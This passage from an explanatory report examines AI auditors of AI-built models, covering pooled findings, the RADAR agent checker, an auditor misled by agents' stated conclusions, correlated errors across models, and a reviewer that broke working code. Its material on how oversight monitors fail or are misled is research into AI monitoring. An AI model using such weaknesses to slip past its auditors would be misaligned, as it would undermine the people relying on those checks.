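A majority vote would have discarded nine of the 20 matches. When a person will confirm each finding anyway, pooling the models' lists makes more sense than taking a vote.

Pooling also increases the number of false alarms. The five audits cost less than $15 and produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' issues. The researchers sorted through those 272 in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. They could dismiss most at a glance because the findings cited evidence. They judged 24 to be strong possible contradictions, all from only five tasks. In one task, the reference program dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts' revisions did not mention it. Tu and colleagues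 suggest that the program's author knew the reason for dropping the samples and didn't think to write it down.

The pooled models' 83% is not directly comparable with the roughly one-fifth of known errors that Brodeur and colleagues' human-only teams found, because the two groups were looking for different things. In BIXBench, 21 of the 24 issues were details missing from instructions. The 83% also depends on which language model decided whether findings matched. The one used counted 20 matches, while two others counted 19 and 17. Neither the 83% nor the one-fifth measures how often an AI auditor would notice a poorly chosen likelihood.

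### Checking the builder's choices as it works

Software can also look for contradictions while the builder is still working. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which records the evidence behind a data-analysis agent's choices. The agent uses eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. It has to state each operation's arguments, including the tables a query uses. RADAR records the results and checks later operations against them.

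If the agent has listed every value in the country column and found only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a query for rows in which the country is "United States" and returns the list so that the agent can correct the query. If the agent has seen only a preview of the column, RADAR skips the check, because "United States" might appear further down.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an earlier agent that also checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks using the same language model. RADAR made 289 silent errors, which are wrong answers that look normal, while DS-STAR made 405. RADAR gave no answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. When the researchers switched off RADAR's checks and feedback, its silent errors rose to 377, so these features account for much of the reduction in silent errors.

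Among the answers the agents delivered, the checks reduced errors in transforming data from 12.4% to 3.7%, but reduced errors in choosing which data to use only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can easily detect that a query is about to combine two five-row lists into 25 rows, but it is harder to detect that the agent has misunderstood which rows the question is about. RADAR leaves that interpretation to the language model.

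So an operation may pass RADAR's checks and still be wrong. In the power-line audit, a similar system could reject a query for "Line 7" if the file calls it "L07", but it would have no grounds for rejecting the choice of a normal distribution. RADAR's records could also help an outside auditor, although Yan and colleagues measured only the agent's results.

### An auditor that repeats what it reads

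An AI auditor may accept the builder's account instead of checking the evidence. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply chain of six AI agents, which handled raw-material certification, manufacture, inspection, freight, distribution and retail. Arslan planted either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record at one of the first five steps, so that at least one later agent could notice the defect.

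Each agent filed a report that stated whether it had found a problem, what kind, where it suspected the problem began, and its evidence. A different language model then acted as the auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered. Arslan ran the experiment with agents based on GPT-4.1 mini and agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step from each of three sets of evidence. The two sets of reports differed only in one clause, "Suspected origin: step N".

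| Agents | Had any agent suspected the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Original documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When none of the GPT-4.1 mini agents had suspected the true origin, the auditor with the full reports was right much less often than the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five steps. In 94% of these cases it named a step that an agent had suggested. Without the clause it did so in 3%, and its accuracy rose to 45.2%. The reports therefore contained useful evidence, but the agents' conclusions led the auditor away from it.

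The auditor also repeated false alarms. In a separate test, the chains had no defect. When an agent wrongly reported a problem, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 63% with the Claude agents. It alleged no defect in any of the 7,996 cases where no agent had reported a problem.

Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had the same weakness. With the clause, they found the true origin in 5% to 46% of the cases where the agents had missed it, depending on the auditor and the agents. Deleting the clause raised these figures by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a simulated software-delivery chain, the increases were 48 and 61 points.

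Removing the clause made the auditor less accurate when an agent had suspected the right step, because it also removed useful information. The overall change depends on how often the agents are wrong:

change = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(right) × loss when right

For the GPT-4.1 mini agents, removing the clause gained 41.2 points when the agents were wrong and lost 14.7 when they were right, so it helps overall if they are wrong more than 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or 26%, of the time. They were wrong in about 60% of cases. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27% of cases, close to their break-even point of 25%, and the auditor's overall accuracy hardly changed. In the software-delivery chain, removing the clause caused no clear loss when the agents were right.

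Arslan concludes that an auditor needs evidence that is independent enough of the conclusions it is checking. Luo and colleagues' results support this, since their AI auditor did little better than chance until it could see the logs and code. The grid company could therefore give its AI auditor the program, the readings and the independent record of the builder's runs, but hold back the builder's conclusions until the auditor has written down its own. The auditor could then compare the two and explain any disagreement. It would still be able to use the useful information in the builder's conclusions, although the experiment did not test this order.

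This rule has limits. Even with the original documents, the auditor named the wrong step or none in about a quarter to two-fifths of cases. The supply chains were simulated, and the auditor had to locate a defect, a narrower task than judging a whole model. Arslan also designed the single-clause test after the main experiment's original hypothesis about shared responsibility had failed. Conclusions can be harder to remove from a probabilistic program, because a comment or a label such as "regularisation" can contain one.

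### Errors that different models share

An auditor with independent evidence can still make the same mistake as the builder. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI coding agents write it instead, using different language models and three programming languages. When they ran 48 versions on a million test cases, at least two versions failed on the same case 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently.

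Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, the programs used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much too large. The mistake appeared in programs written by agents from different companies and in all three languages.

The versions still differed enough for majority voting to help. When Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The 1986 experiment also found shared failures, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

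Language models may share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even two different kinds of AI judge shared errors, and that switching to higher-tier models did not remove them.

An auditor model from another company may still make the same errors as the model it audits. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had language models propose quotations for or against a claim. An auditor then judged each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. When the proposer was a Qwen model, using a Gemma auditor instead of a Qwen one did not make the results more independent. When the Qwen and Gemma models judged claims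 on their own, they were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes were both wrong about 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65. Hiding the proposer's opinion from the auditor did not prevent errors that the models would have made anyway.

The models' misses also overlapped in the BIXBench audits. Four of the 24 issues had no exact match from any of the five models. If the models had missed issues independently, their individual detection rates imply that there would have been only about one such issue.

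A different model can still find errors that the builder misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model.

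The AI system that built a model can also be useful in reviewing it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), language models reviewed 89 of their own programs that software had proved insecure, and flagged 70 of them. The test included no secure programs, so it doesn't show how often the models would have flagged one by mistake.

A second AI system can do harm if it is allowed to change the work it reviews. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, where the reviewer rewrote each program without running it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by Codex GPT-5.5, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because Codex repaired three faulty programs and broke 13 working ones. An AI auditor should therefore report a fault with the evidence for it and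 leave the world model unchanged until someone has confirmed the fault.

Using several AI auditors helps most with mistakes that only some of them make, and much less if they all learned the same mistake or received the same incomplete instructions. For example, three AI auditors might all accept a normal distribution for yearly peaks because it is a common choice. A new measurement, or a grid engineer who remembers a fault on the neighbouring line, could provide more independent evidence than a fourth language model.

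### What the person still has to do

The company first has to choose the model's intended use, because this determines which findings matter. An AI auditor that doesn't know about the 154 MW limit, for example, might rate the normal distribution as a minor concern. Tu and colleagues warn that their system's severity ratings are not calibrated, so a person shouldn't rely only on them to decide what to read.

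A person also has to sample the AI auditor's work, including the parts it approved, because checking only the faults it reported would reveal false alarms but not missed errors. Suppose the AI auditor has approved all 3,600 modelling decisions in an environment model. If a person checks 59 of them at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty, which still allows almost 180 faulty decisions. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, they would have to check 299 and find no errors. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 100 hours, and as many as 35 faulty decisions could remain.

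These figures also assume that the person recognises every error in the sample, which seems unlikely given the experiments on human auditors. A random sample could easily miss the one decision that determines the chance of an overload, so the person should also read the most influential decisions.

Finally, someone has to accept or reject the assumptions that no test can settle. To help assess the assumption of a normal distribution, an AI auditor could search the records for faults that diverted power onto the line, calculate how heavy a tail would break the company's limit, and present the best case for each alternative. It might judge the assumption better than the engineer, but the company couldn't confirm that judgement the way it can confirm a certificate or a contradiction in the code. An engineer who accepts the assumption should record the use for which it was accepted and the evidence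 that would change the decision, such as a plan to connect a new data centre.
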